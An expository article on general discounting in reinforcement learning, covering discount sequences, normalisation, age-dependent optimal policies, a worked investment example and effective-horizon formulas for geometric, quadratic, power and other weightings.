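# Discount functions and effective horizons in reinforcement learning with general discounting

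## Agents, rewards and the need to weight the future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error, with a numerical reward as their measure of success. A discount function gives each future reward a weight, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted sum of its rewards. The usual weights shrink by a constant factor with every step of delay. This is called geometric or exponential discounting. General discounting also allows other sequences of non-negative weights.

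### The interaction loop

At each time step t, an agent takes an action a_t, and its environment responds with an observation o_t and a reward r_t, which together make up the percept e_t. The history through step t is the sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal.

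A policy is a function that assigns to every history, including those that never occur, a probability distribution over the next action. An environment is a function that assigns to every history and action a probability distribution over the next percept. Together, they determine the probability of every history. We calculate it by multiplying, step by step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the percept that followed. "Expected reward" always means the expectation under this distribution over histories.

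The theory usually assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to fit this interval because, as Leike points out, replacing each reward r by cr + d, with c positive, does not change the optimal policies. Treating the agent and environment as separate is a bigger idealisation. It suits a program that plays chess or Go, but a robot and the computer that runs its policy are both part of the world the robot acts on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses this set-up, with geometric discounting as the default and general discount sequences in an appendix.

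### How much of the past matters

In the most general environments, the next percept may depend on the entire history. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, illustrate this with a diner who chooses pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Pizza is worth 1.0, or 0.7 when repeated, and Chinese food is worth 0.8, or 0.5 when repeated. Alternating therefore earns an average of 0.9 an evening, compared with 0.7 for pizza every night, but a rule that looks only at the present evening cannot discover this. In this example, the diner needs to remember only the previous meal. If the diner tired of a dish a little more with every serving ever eaten, remembering any fixed number of meals would not be enough.

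A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. The observation, called a state, then contains everything the agent needs to make a good decision. According to Leike, most Atari video games are Markov decision processes if the last four screen frames form one observation. The smallest case is the bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It has a single state, and only the choice of machine matters.

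An ergodic Markov decision process is, informally, one without traps (Aslanides, 2016, *AIXIJS*). The formal definitions vary in strength. Leike requires that under every policy the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. A maze without one-way doors meets Hutter's condition but not Leike's, because an agent could choose to stand in a corner forever. Hutter's weaker condition is enough for his results on learning under general discounting.

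Much of the classical theory makes the strong assumption of ergodicity. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that the real world is not ergodic, since a robot that loses an arm cannot undo the loss, and that no agent observes the world completely. So a definition of the agent's goal should make sense for any history-based environment, including those with traps.

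### Why the plain sum will not do

The obvious objective, maximising the sum r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …, cannot rank policies whose totals are infinite. An agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 1 at every thousandth step both have an infinite total, though the first is clearly better.

The simplest repair is to fix the agent's lifetime at m steps and maximise the total reward over those steps or, equivalently, the average reward U_m = (r_1 + … + r_m)/m. This is sensible in many practical settings. Hutter objects, however, that designers often do not know the lifetime in advance, because how long they let a system run may depend on how well it performs. He also objects that U_m gives a reward at step 1 the same weight as a reward at step m. For theorists, a fixed m has the further drawback of ruling out questions about the agent's long-run behaviour, because the current step can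 never pass m.

It is tempting to remove the arbitrary m by letting it grow without limit. Hutter shows with a small example how badly this can go. The agent has two actions, a and b, and earns nothing until it first plays b. If that happens at step k, it receives a single payment of (k − 1)/k. The payment is therefore 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and so on towards 1. Putting off the switch by one more step always raises it, by

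k/(k + 1) − (k − 1)/k = 1/(k(k + 1)).

An agent with lifetime m therefore does best to wait until its last step to switch, when it receives (m − 1)/m. That is 0.9 for a lifetime of ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. As m grows, the best switching step moves off to infinity. The limiting policy, which Hutter describes with the comment "Immortal agents are lazy", chooses action a at every step and receives no reward, although rewards arbitrarily close to 1 were available.

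The limits cannot be exchanged here. The best totals tend to 1, but the policies that achieve them tend to a policy worth 0. Maximizing the limit of U_m, instead of taking the limit of the policies, does not solve the problem either. A single reward adds at most 1/m to an average over m steps, so in the limit every switching time scores 0, as does never switching. More generally, changing the first N rewards changes U_m by at most N/m, so an agent that performs badly for its first million steps can have the same limiting average as one that performs well from the start.

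An agent cannot always maximise the limit of its average reward, because that limit may not exist. For example, if the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before, the running average keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3. The relevant limits do exist in ergodic Markov decision processes, which is why, as Hutter notes, most analyses cover only that case.

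Chess programs often look ahead a fixed number of moves from the current position, so the window moves forward as the game proceeds. An agent that plans this way can abandon its own plan at every step.

### Samuelson's discounted utility

The standard remedy gives later rewards less weight, and it comes from economics. Its usual point of origin is Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" of 1937. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues, Samuelson was after something else. He wanted to measure the satisfaction that people derive from income, on a scale where differences between levels of satisfaction have a meaning. To do so he imagined a person who receives a sum of money, faces constant prices, and spreads the spending over a period from time 0 to time b. He supposed that this person maximises

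J = ∫ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt, taken from 0 to b,

where x(t) is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) the satisfaction it gives at that moment, and π a constant rate of discount. Given the interest rate and π, an economist could then work back from the observed spending pattern to the shape of U. The discount was a step in this procedure. It was not there to tame an infinite sum either, since Samuelson's period had an end.

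He took the rate as constant "for simplicity", and Fievet quotes him admitting that it is "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form. He also observed that a person who restarted the discounting at each later moment would still make the same decisions, which is important for agents that replan at every step.

Lattimore and Hutter restate the model in discrete time. The agent at time t values its future as the sum of d_(k−t) r_k over all k ≥ t, so the weight of a reward depends only on the delay k − t. They object that the model, as economists usually apply it, cannot represent a preference for a steady life over a turbulent one with the same discounted total, or the way a person grows tired of pizza. A history-based environment largely removes both problems, because today's reward may depend on everything that came before. It does not resolve their third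 objection, which is that the weights cannot change with the agent's age. Children plan a few months ahead, or at most some years, while adults also think of retirement, and a single set of delay weights cannot describe both.

### What geometric discounting buys, and what it fixes

Samuelson's constant rate becomes, in discrete time, a constant factor γ = e^(−π) between 0 and 1. The discounted value at time t is then

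V_t = (1 − γ)(r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …).

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front turns the sum into a weighted average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does V_t. Its expectation is a single number for each policy, so any two policies can be compared. Leike, relying on a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter, states that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if the rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the weights have a finite sum.

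With geometric discounting, the agent that postponed forever switches after finitely many steps. Switching at step k is now worth γ^k (k − 1)/k, up to a constant. From step 2 on, waiting one more step multiplies this value by γk²/(k² − 1), which exceeds 1 only while k is below 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 the agent switches at step 5 and receives a reward of 4/5; with γ = 0.999 it switches at step 32 and receives 31/32. Lattimore and Hutter reach the same conclusion for an almost identical environment. As γ approaches 1, however, the switching step grows without bound, and the limiting policy waits forever. One therefore has to fix γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter raises the question of how to choose it.

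In Markov decision processes, geometric discounting also allows the optimal policy to be stationary, meaning that it picks the action from the current state alone. This probably explains much of the scheme's popularity. An agent that finds itself in the same state at step 5 and at step 5,000 faces the same transition probabilities and the same relative weights 1, γ, γ², …, so the same action is best both times. A designer can therefore store one action per state instead of one per history. Hutter warned in 2002 that under other weights, optimal policies are in general not stationary. For example, if an agent has a fixed lifetime, an investment that pays off after ten steps is worth making early on but not when fewer than ten steps remain. Even with geometric weights, the policy can depend on the state alone only if the agent knows which process it is in. While it is still learning, the best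 action also depends on what it has learned so far.

The drawback of geometric discounting is that it gives the agent a single time scale for its whole life, of the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.95 that is 20 steps, and a reward 100 steps away has about 0.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Hutter estimates that such an agent plans about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and calls it an illusion that geometric discounting removes the arbitrary lifetime. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for any γ some task requires looking further ahead. The agent's planning range also doesn't grow with experience, so after ten million steps it looks exactly as far ahead as it did on the first.

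### Questions for any set of weights

A designer who gives up the geometric form has to check properties that γ^k guaranteed. The first is whether the weights have a finite sum, so that every policy has a value. The second is how far ahead the weights make the agent look, and whether that distance grows, shrinks or stays the same as the agent ages. The third is whether the agent at step 1,000 will still want to carry out the plan it made at step 1, if it has learned nothing new in between. If it won't, the designer also has to decide how the agent should deal with its own future changes of mind.

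An agent exploring an unknown environment gives up reward now for reward later, so the weights help determine whether it explores enough to eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Observers will usually judge the agent by its average reward over a long run, so it also matters how a high discounted value relates to that average. Finally, the designer needs a reason for choosing particular weights. Samuelson chose a constant discount rate for its simplicity.

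## Discount sequences and the normalisation factor

A discount sequence is a list of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, …, one for each time step, with a finite sum. The steps count from the agent's start. The reward at step 100 therefore has the weight γ_100 whether the agent is looking ahead from step 1 or from step 99. Hutter used this form in 2002 to get rid of the fixed lifetime m. His definition needs two more quantities. The first is the normalisation factor,

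Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …,

which is the discount mass that remains from step t on. The second is the discounted value at step t,

V_t = (γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) r_(t+2) + …)/Γ_t.

If the rewards are random, the value of a policy is the expectation of this expression, given the history so far. The fractions γ_k/Γ_t add up to 1, so V_t is a weighted average of future rewards. It lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do, and an agent that earns reward c at every step has value c at every age. With γ_k = γ^k, the mass is Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), and V_t is the usual geometrically discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ.

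### Why the sum of the weights must be finite

If the weights have a finite sum, V_t exists for every bounded sequence of rewards. Weights that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do, and the total can then be infinite, as it can without discounting. The quadratic weights γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)) have a finite sum. Each equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the sum from step t onward telescopes to Γ_t = 1/t. Power weights k^(−β) have a finite sum for every β above 1. Hutter also lists the weights 1/(k ln² k), defined from k = 2, whose sum is finite but converges very slowly. Their remaining mass falls roughly like 1/ln t and is still about 0.07 after a million steps, when the quadratic mass is down to a millionth.

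A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can use discount weights whose sum over all future steps is infinite. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested hyperbolic weights of the form 1/(1 + κd)^β for a reward d steps away. They note that β must exceed 1 for the sum to be finite, but they ran their experiments with β = 1. The infinite sum did no harm because their planner searched only ten steps ahead, so it added at most ten terms.

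The condition also has a more concrete interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) mentions that a discount function can describe the chance that the process ends. The paper uses continuous time, but the idea can also be stated in discrete steps. Suppose that the weights never increase and that γ_1 = 1, and let γ_k be the probability that the agent is still running at step k. The sum of all γ_k r_k is then the expected total reward before the agent stops, and the sum of the weights is its expected lifetime. With weights 1/k, the agent is certain to stop eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite.

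Under any discount sequence, geometric or not, the agent that put off its payment forever would eventually take it. Switching at step k is worth γ_k (k − 1)/k, which tends to zero as k grows, so some finite step must be best. With quadratic weights, the best step is 2, where the payment is only 1/2. The finite sum of the weights therefore ensures that a best plan exists here, but it doesn't make the agent patient.

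The definition does not require the weights to fall from one step to the next. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) add this requirement in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, based on the economic principle that people do not value future rewards more than present ones. The definition also allows a fixed lifetime. If the weights are 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, V_1 is the average reward U_m. After step m, however, Γ_t is 0, so V_t would require dividing by zero. Hutter's 2006 definition therefore requires Γ_t to be positive at every step.

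### What dividing by Γ_t changes

At any given step, Γ_t is a positive number that does not depend on what the agent does. Dividing every policy's value by Γ_t does not change how the policies rank, so, as Hutter remarks, the optimal policy is the same with or without the division.

The division matters when one compares values at different ages. Without it, rewards between 0 and 1 give a value of at most Γ_t. Since Γ_t is the tail of a convergent series, it tends to zero, and so would every policy's value in every environment. With quadratic weights, for example, an agent that earns 1 at every step and another that earns 0.5 have undivided values of 1 and 0.5 at step 1, but 0.001 and 0.0005 at step 1,000. The gap shrinks a thousandfold although neither agent changes its behaviour. Dividing by Γ_1000 = 1/1,000 restores the values 1 and 0.5.

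Any claim about long-run learning depends on dividing values by the normalisation factor. A natural test of learning is whether the gap between an agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero. Without the division, every agent would pass this test, including one that never earns any reward.

Moghimi and colleagues divide by the current weight γ_t instead of the remaining mass Γ_t, so that the present reward always counts in full. For geometric discounting, the two conventions differ only by the constant factor 1 − γ. For quadratic discounting, dividing by γ_t gives a steady reward of 1 the value Γ_t/γ_t = t + 1, which grows from 2 at step 1 to 1,001 at step 1,000. This causes no difficulty in the part of their paper where the process ends at a known step, but for an agent that may run forever, dividing by Γ_t is more convenient because the values stay between 0 and 1.

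### From one step to the next

The definition of V_t involves infinitely many rewards, but two neighbouring values are related in a simple way. Multiplying V_t by Γ_t and splitting off the first reward gives

Γ_t V_t = γ_t r_t + Γ_(t+1) V_(t+1).

Now write λ_t = Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t for the share of the mass that remains after the present step. The present step takes up the rest, so γ_t/Γ_t = 1 − λ_t, and dividing by Γ_t gives

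V_t = (1 − λ_t) r_t + λ_t V_(t+1).

The value is thus a weighted average of the present reward and the value one step later. For geometric discounting, λ_t is γ at every step. For quadratic discounting, λ_t is t/(t + 1), so the present reward has a weight of 1/2 at step 1, 1/10 at step 9 and 1/100 at step 99.

| Discounting | Weight γ_k | Remaining mass Γ_t | Share λ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^t/(1 − γ) | γ |
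| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/t | t/(t + 1) |
| Power, β above 1 | k^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about 1 − (β − 1)/t |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t)/(m − t + 1) |

In a random environment, the same relation holds in expectation. The value of an action is the expectation of (1 − λ_t) r_t + λ_t V_(t+1) over the possible percepts, and the optimal agent picks an action with the highest value. This is the general-discount form of the Bellman equation, the basis of most methods for computing good policies. The appendix of *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses it to extend proofs written for geometric discounting, replacing γ with Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t and γ^l with Γ_(t+l)/Γ_t. The extension covers only sequences that fall at least as fast as some geometric one. Quadratic weights do not qualify, because the ratio of neighbouring weights, t/(t + 2), tends to 1.

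A designer can also use the recursion to compute the weights from the shares λ_t. The mass at step t is Γ_1 times the product λ_1 λ_2 … λ_(t−1), and the weight γ_t is the difference between Γ_t and Γ_(t+1). The shares can take any values between 0 and 1, as long as this product tends to zero. For quadratic discounting the product is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · (t − 1)/t = 1/t. If λ_t were 1 − 1/(t + 1)², the product would never fall below 1/2. Half of the mass would then lie beyond every finite step, so no discount sequence has these shares. The relative weight an agent gives the present can therefore keep shrinking as the agent ages, but only at a limited pace.

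Hutter rearranges the recursion as

V_t = V_(t+1) + (γ_t/Γ_t)(r_t − V_(t+1)).

This form implies that the value can change by at most γ_t/Γ_t in a single step, because rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1. This bound is 0.1 at every age for a geometric agent with γ = 0.9. For a quadratic agent it is 1/(t + 1), or 0.001 at step 999.

When λ_t tends to 1, computing an optimal policy becomes harder. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. With geometric weights, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so for γ = 0.9 an initial error of 1 is below 0.01 after 44 rounds. With quadratic weights, no single factor below 1 gives such a bound at every age. Moghimi and colleagues face the same problem with hyperbolic weights, where the ratio of each weight to the previous one tends to 1. They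 first assume a known final step and compute the policy backwards from it, then turn to problems without an end.

### The best action can depend on age

Geometric discounting allows a stationary optimal policy in a Markov decision process because its λ_t is constant. If λ_t changes with t, the agent weighs present against future reward differently each time it visits a state, so the best action may depend on the agent's age as well as the state. An agent that knows the process needs no other information about its history.

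Moghimi and colleagues retell an example from earlier work in which an agent can have $1 now or $1.10 one step later. A geometric agent waits if 1.1γ > 1, or γ above about 0.909, and it makes the same choice at every age. They point out that some hyperbolic weights lead to taking the dollar at step 0 and waiting at step 365. Quadratic weights have a similar effect. With them, waiting is worth 1.1 · t/(t + 2) times as much as taking the dollar at once. This ratio equals 1 at t = 20, so the agent takes the dollar before step 20, is indifferent at step 20, and waits after it.

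### A worked example: when to invest

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 0.5 at every step. At any time it can instead invest, which gives no reward for ten steps and then a reward of 1 at every step forever. This is a deterministic Markov decision process with eleven states: a working state, where the agent chooses, nine waiting states, and a final state with reward 1.

If the agent invests at step s, it gives up 0.5 per step from step s on and receives 1 per step from step s + 10 on. Measured in undivided value, the gain over never investing is

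G(s) = Γ_(s+10) − Γ_s/2.

For geometric weights, this gain equals γ^s (γ^10 − 0.5)/(1 − γ). It is positive when γ^10 exceeds 0.5, which happens when γ is above about 0.933. The gain then shrinks with every step of delay, so the agent invests at once. Below the threshold, investing at any step is a loss, so the agent never invests. With γ = 0.9, a geometric agent still earns 0.5 per step after a million steps, although it could have earned twice as much for almost all of that time.

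For quadratic weights, the gain is

G(s) = 1/(s + 10) − 1/(2s).

It is negative up to step 9, zero at step 10 and positive from step 11 on. At age 11 the agent would therefore rather invest than never invest, but waiting would be better still. To find the best starting step, compare investing at step s with investing one step later. The delay gains an extra 0.5 at step s, worth γ_s/2, and loses the reward of 1 at step s + 10, worth γ_(s+10). All other rewards are the same, so the agent should keep waiting as long as γ_s/2 is greater than γ_(s+10).

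At step 23, γ_s/2 is 1/1,104 and γ_(s+10) is 1/1,122, so waiting one more step still increases the gain. At step 24, they are 1/1,200 and 1/1,190, so waiting reduces the gain. The same is true at every later step, because the ratio γ_(s+10)/γ_s keeps rising towards 1. The best step to invest is therefore 24, where the gain is 0.008578, compared with 0.008564 at step 23 and 0.008571 at step 25.

The following table gives the discounted value of three plans for a quadratic agent that is still in the working state. Each value is a weighted average of the rewards from the agent's current age on.

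| Age | Never invest | Invest now | Invest at step 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.543 |
| 11 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.654 |
| 24 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

Investing at step 24 is the best plan at each of these ages, including age 1. Seen from age t, investing at a later step s has the value 0.5 + G(s)/Γ_t. The age t affects this value only through the positive factor 1/Γ_t, which cannot change which s is best. At step 1 the agent already plans to work for 23 steps and invest at step 24, and it later does so. It takes different actions in the same state at steps 23 and 24, but it never changes its plan. A general proof shows that the agent keeps to its plan under every discount sequence.

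No stationary policy can match this plan. At age 1, always investing in the working state has a value of 0.091, and never investing has a value of 0.5. The best plan has a value of 0.509, which is only slightly higher because rewards after step 33 have only 1/34 of the total weight. At age 24, the best plan has a value of 0.706, while never investing still has a value of 0.5.

Age can also have the opposite effect on the decision. In this example, an agent with a fixed lifetime invests only if more than 20 steps remain. Lamont and colleagues simulated a similar choice between a small immediate reward and a reward of 1,000 at the end of six steps. Throughout each run, their geometric agents took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and waited for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. The agent switched back and forth only at γ = 0.5, which they attribute to errors in its approximate search.

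With power weights k^(−β), the designer can change when the agent invests by choosing β. The agent waits until (s/(s + 10))^β reaches 0.5, which happens at step 12 for β = 1.1, step 25 for β = 2 and step 39 for β = 3.

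## The effective horizon and how to compute it

In the investment example, a quadratic agent waits until step 24 to give up ten steps of income for a later gain, while a geometric agent with γ = 0.9 never does. Their discount functions spread weight over the future differently. The effective horizon measures this spread as the number of steps an agent must look ahead to cover a given share of the remaining weight.

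Let ε be a number between 0 and 1. The ε-effective horizon at step t is

H_t(ε) = the smallest h for which Γ_(t+h) ≤ εΓ_t.

The next h steps, from t to t + h − 1, then account for at least a share 1 − ε of the remaining mass, and all later steps together account for at most a share ε. Such an h always exists because Γ_t is positive and Γ_(t+h) tends to zero as h grows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this definition, and so does *A Model-Free Universal AI*, with η in place of ε.

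Two especially useful values of ε are 1/2, which gives the half-mass horizon, and 0.01, which gives the 1% horizon. A quadratic agent at age 100 has a remaining mass of 1/100. The mass falls to 1/200 at step 200 and to 1/10,000 at step 10,000, so the half-mass horizon is 100 steps and the 1% horizon is 9,900. For a geometric agent with γ = 0.99, the horizons are 69 and 459 steps at every age.

### The truncation bound

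The effective horizon limits how much the distant future can matter. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and split the discounted value after h steps:

V_t = (γ_t r_t + … + γ_(t+h−1) r_(t+h−1))/Γ_t + (γ_(t+h) r_(t+h) + γ_(t+h+1) r_(t+h+1) + …)/Γ_t.

The second part ranges from 0, if all later rewards are 0, to Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t, if they are all 1. For h = H_t(ε), this upper limit is at most ε, so what happens after H_t(ε) steps changes the value by at most ε. In a random environment, these limits hold for every outcome, so they also hold for the expectation. Leike proves the bound for every environment, policy and history.

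The bound is tight. A quadratically discounting agent at age 100 that receives a reward of 0 for the next 100 steps and 1 at every later step has a value of exactly 1/2.

Leike also bounds the difference in value between two policies. If the policies behave identically for h steps starting at step t, they have the same expected rewards over those steps, so their values at t differ by at most Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t.

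A planner can therefore look only H_t(ε) steps ahead and still find a plan within ε of the best. If it picks the plan that maximises the first part of the sum, the optimal plan does no better on that part and gains at most ε from the second. This guarantee applies at the step when the planner makes the plan. As Leike notes, a policy that is within ε of the optimum at the start may fall further behind later. A planner that replans at every step can make a new error each time, and with geometric weights these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, using this bound to guarantee a total loss of at most 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001, so the planner must look 917 steps ahead instead of 459.

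### Other definitions of the horizon

Hutter set ε to 1/2 in his 2006 paper, so his effective horizon is H_t(1/2). In 2002, he had described it more loosely as the h for which the weights from t to t + h have roughly the same sum as the weights from t + h onwards. Both sums include the weight at t + h, which makes little difference if the horizon is long.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, write H_t(p) for the smallest h at which the weights from step t to step t + h, including both ends, make up more than a share p of Γ_t. Here p is the share that the agent has covered, whereas ε is the share that is left. Their sum also contains h + 1 weights instead of h. In terms of the remaining mass, their condition is

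Γ_(t+h+1) < (1 − p)Γ_t.

With p = 1 − ε, their horizon is therefore usually one step shorter than H_t(ε). For γ = 0.99, their half-mass horizon is 68 instead of 69. The two horizons agree if the remaining mass equals εΓ_t exactly at some step, because their strict inequality then requires one more step. For example, the quadratic agent at age 100 has a half-mass horizon of 100 under both definitions.

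Confusing p with ε causes much larger errors than the one-step shift. For γ = 0.99, H_t(0.01) is 459 in Leike's notation and 1 in Lattimore and Hutter's.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term in an unrelated sense, as a measure of how hard a task is for reinforcement learning. This measure varies from task to task, and the paper's results cover grid worlds such as LavaCrossing and SimpleCrossing. H_t(ε) depends only on the discount sequence and the agent's age, so a quadratic agent at age 100 has a half-mass horizon of 100 in every grid world.

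### The quasi-horizon

Hutter's 2006 proofs mostly use a related quantity, the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t, which is the number of steps the remaining discount mass would last if every step used as much of it as step t does. It is easier to handle than H_t(ε) because it doesn't require choosing ε or rounding to whole steps.

If the weights describe the chance of survival, Γ_t/γ_t is also the expected number of steps the agent has left, including the present one. This is because an agent running at step t is still running at step k with probability γ_k/γ_t, and these probabilities add up to Γ_t/γ_t over k ≥ t. For γ = 0.99, the expected number is 100 steps at every age. For quadratic weights it is t + 1, so it grows with the agent's age.

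If the weights never increase, the quasi-horizon gives a lower bound on the effective horizon. Each of the next h steps uses up at most γ_t, so Γ_(t+h) is at least Γ_t − hγ_t. It follows that

H_t(ε) ≥ (1 − ε)Γ_t/γ_t.

With a fixed lifetime, the two sides are equal up to rounding. There is no similar upper bound, because the weights may fall quickly at first and slowly later. For the near-harmonic weights 1/(k ln² k) at age 100, the quasi-horizon is about 460 steps and the half-mass horizon about 10,000.

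To find the effective horizon from quasi-horizons, one needs their values at later steps as well. At each step s, the mass shrinks by the factor 1 − γ_s/Γ_s. If the quasi-horizon Q(s) = Γ_s/γ_s is long, the logarithm of this factor is close to −1/Q(s). Treating s as continuous, H_t(ε) is then approximately the h that solves

∫ ds/Q(s) = ln(1/ε), taken from t to t + h.

If Q is constant, this gives h = Q ln(1/ε). For Q = 100, the half-mass horizon is 69.3 and the 1% horizon is 460.5, close to the exact values of 69 and 459. If Q(s) = cs with c constant, the solution is h = t(ε^(−c) − 1), which grows in proportion to age.

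### Deriving the horizon for common sequences

One can compute H_t(ε) by finding Γ_t, solving Γ_(t+h) = εΓ_t for h, and rounding up. The first step is often the hardest, since few sequences have a simple formula for Γ_t. If the weights follow a decreasing function f, the integral of f from t to infinity is usually a good enough approximation. It underestimates Γ_t by at most γ_t. The relative error is therefore at most one divided by the quasi-horizon, so the approximation works best for far-sighted agents.

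With a fixed lifetime m and equal weights, Γ_t = m − t + 1. After h steps, m − t + 1 − h is left, so h must be at least (1 − ε)(m − t + 1). This horizon shrinks as t increases.

For geometric weights, Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t = γ^h, and the age t cancels. The condition γ^h ≤ ε gives

h ≥ ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ).

Under geometric discounting, the half-mass horizon is ln 2/ln(1/γ). Rounded up to whole steps, it is 14 for γ = 0.95 and 693 for γ = 0.999. The table in Hutter's 2006 paper has this formula, but the introduction misprints it as about ln(1/γ). That expression gives a hundredth of a step for γ = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

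The sub-geometric weights e^(−√k)/√k fall more slowly than any geometric sequence but faster than any power. Substituting u = √x in the integral gives Γ_t ≈ 2e^(−√t). The mass has shrunk to the share ε when

√(t + h) = √t + ln(1/ε).

Squaring both sides gives h ≈ 2√t ln(1/ε) + ln²(1/ε). Leike's table has √t instead of 2√t in the first term. At age 100, omitting the factor of 2 gives a half-mass horizon of about 7 steps, but about 70 per cent of the mass remains after 7 steps, which supports including the factor.

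Quadratic weights need no approximation. Since Γ_t = 1/t, the condition is t/(t + h) ≤ ε, or h ≥ t(1/ε − 1).

For power weights k^(−β), the integral gives Γ_t ≈ t^(1−β)/(β − 1). The ratio Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t is then approximately (1 + h/t)^(1−β), and setting it equal to ε gives

h ≈ t(ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1).

The horizon is a fixed multiple of age, but the multiple grows very quickly as β approaches 1. For the half-mass horizon, the multiple is about 0.41 when β = 3, 1 when β = 2, 3 when β = 1.5, 1,023 when β = 1.1, and 2^100 − 1 (about 10^30) when β = 1.01.

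For near-harmonic weights, the integral from t onward is 1/ln t. The remaining mass falls to a fraction ε of this when ln(t + h) = (ln t)/ε, or t + h = t^(1/ε). So the half-mass horizon is about t² − t, and the 1% horizon is about t^100.

| Discounting | Weight γ_k | Remaining mass Γ_t | Effective horizon H_t(ε), before rounding up | Quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) | m − t + 1 |
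| Geometric | γ^k | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Sub-geometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 2e^(−√t) | about 2√t ln(1/ε) + ln²(1/ε) | about 2√t |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/t | t(1/ε − 1) | t + 1 |
| Power, β above 1 | k^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about t(ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1) | about t/(β − 1) |
| Near-harmonic, from k = 2 | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln t | about t^(1/ε) − t | about t ln t |

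The next table gives the half-mass horizon and the 1% horizon at two ages.

| Discounting | Half-mass, age 100 | 1%, age 100 | Half-mass, age 10,000 | 1%, age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | 9,951 | 19,702 | 5,001 | 9,901 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 459 | 69 | 459 |
| Sub-geometric | about 14 | about 113 | about 139 | about 942 |
| Power, β = 3 | about 41 | about 900 | about 4,100 | about 90,000 |
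| Quadratic | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | about 10^32 | about 10^202 | about 10^34 | about 10^204 |
| Near-harmonic | about 10^4 | about 10^200 | about 10^8 | about 10^400 |

For a sequence that is not in the table, a computer can find the horizon by doubling h until Γ_(t+h) falls below εΓ_t, then repeatedly halving the interval between the last two values of h. This works because Γ never increases. Adding up weights one at a time is impractical for sequences that decay slowly, so the program needs a formula or an integral for the tail.

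### Four kinds of growth

The horizon can stay bounded as the agent ages, grow more slowly than age, grow in proportion to age, or grow faster than age.

Leike calls the effective horizon bounded if, for every ε, H_t(ε) has an upper bound that holds at every age t. Checking a single ε is enough. For example, if the half-mass horizon never exceeds c steps, the remaining discount mass at least halves every c steps. Seven halvings leave at most 1/128 of it, so the 1% horizon never exceeds 7c steps.

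According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the horizon is bounded if the ratio of neighbouring weights, γ_(t+1)/γ_t, eventually stays below some λ < 1. From then on, moving h steps ahead multiplies every weight by at most λ^h, so Γ_(t+h) ≤ λ^h Γ_t. The horizon is then at most as long as that of a geometric agent with constant λ. The finitely many earlier ages cannot make the horizon unbounded.

Hutter showed in 2002 that the effective horizon grows without bound if the ratio of neighbouring weights, γ_(t+1)/γ_t, tends to 1. For any fixed h, the ratio γ_(t+h)/γ_t then also tends to 1, so the next h steps' share of the remaining mass tends to 0. Sub-geometric, power and near-harmonic weights all have neighbouring ratios that tend to 1.

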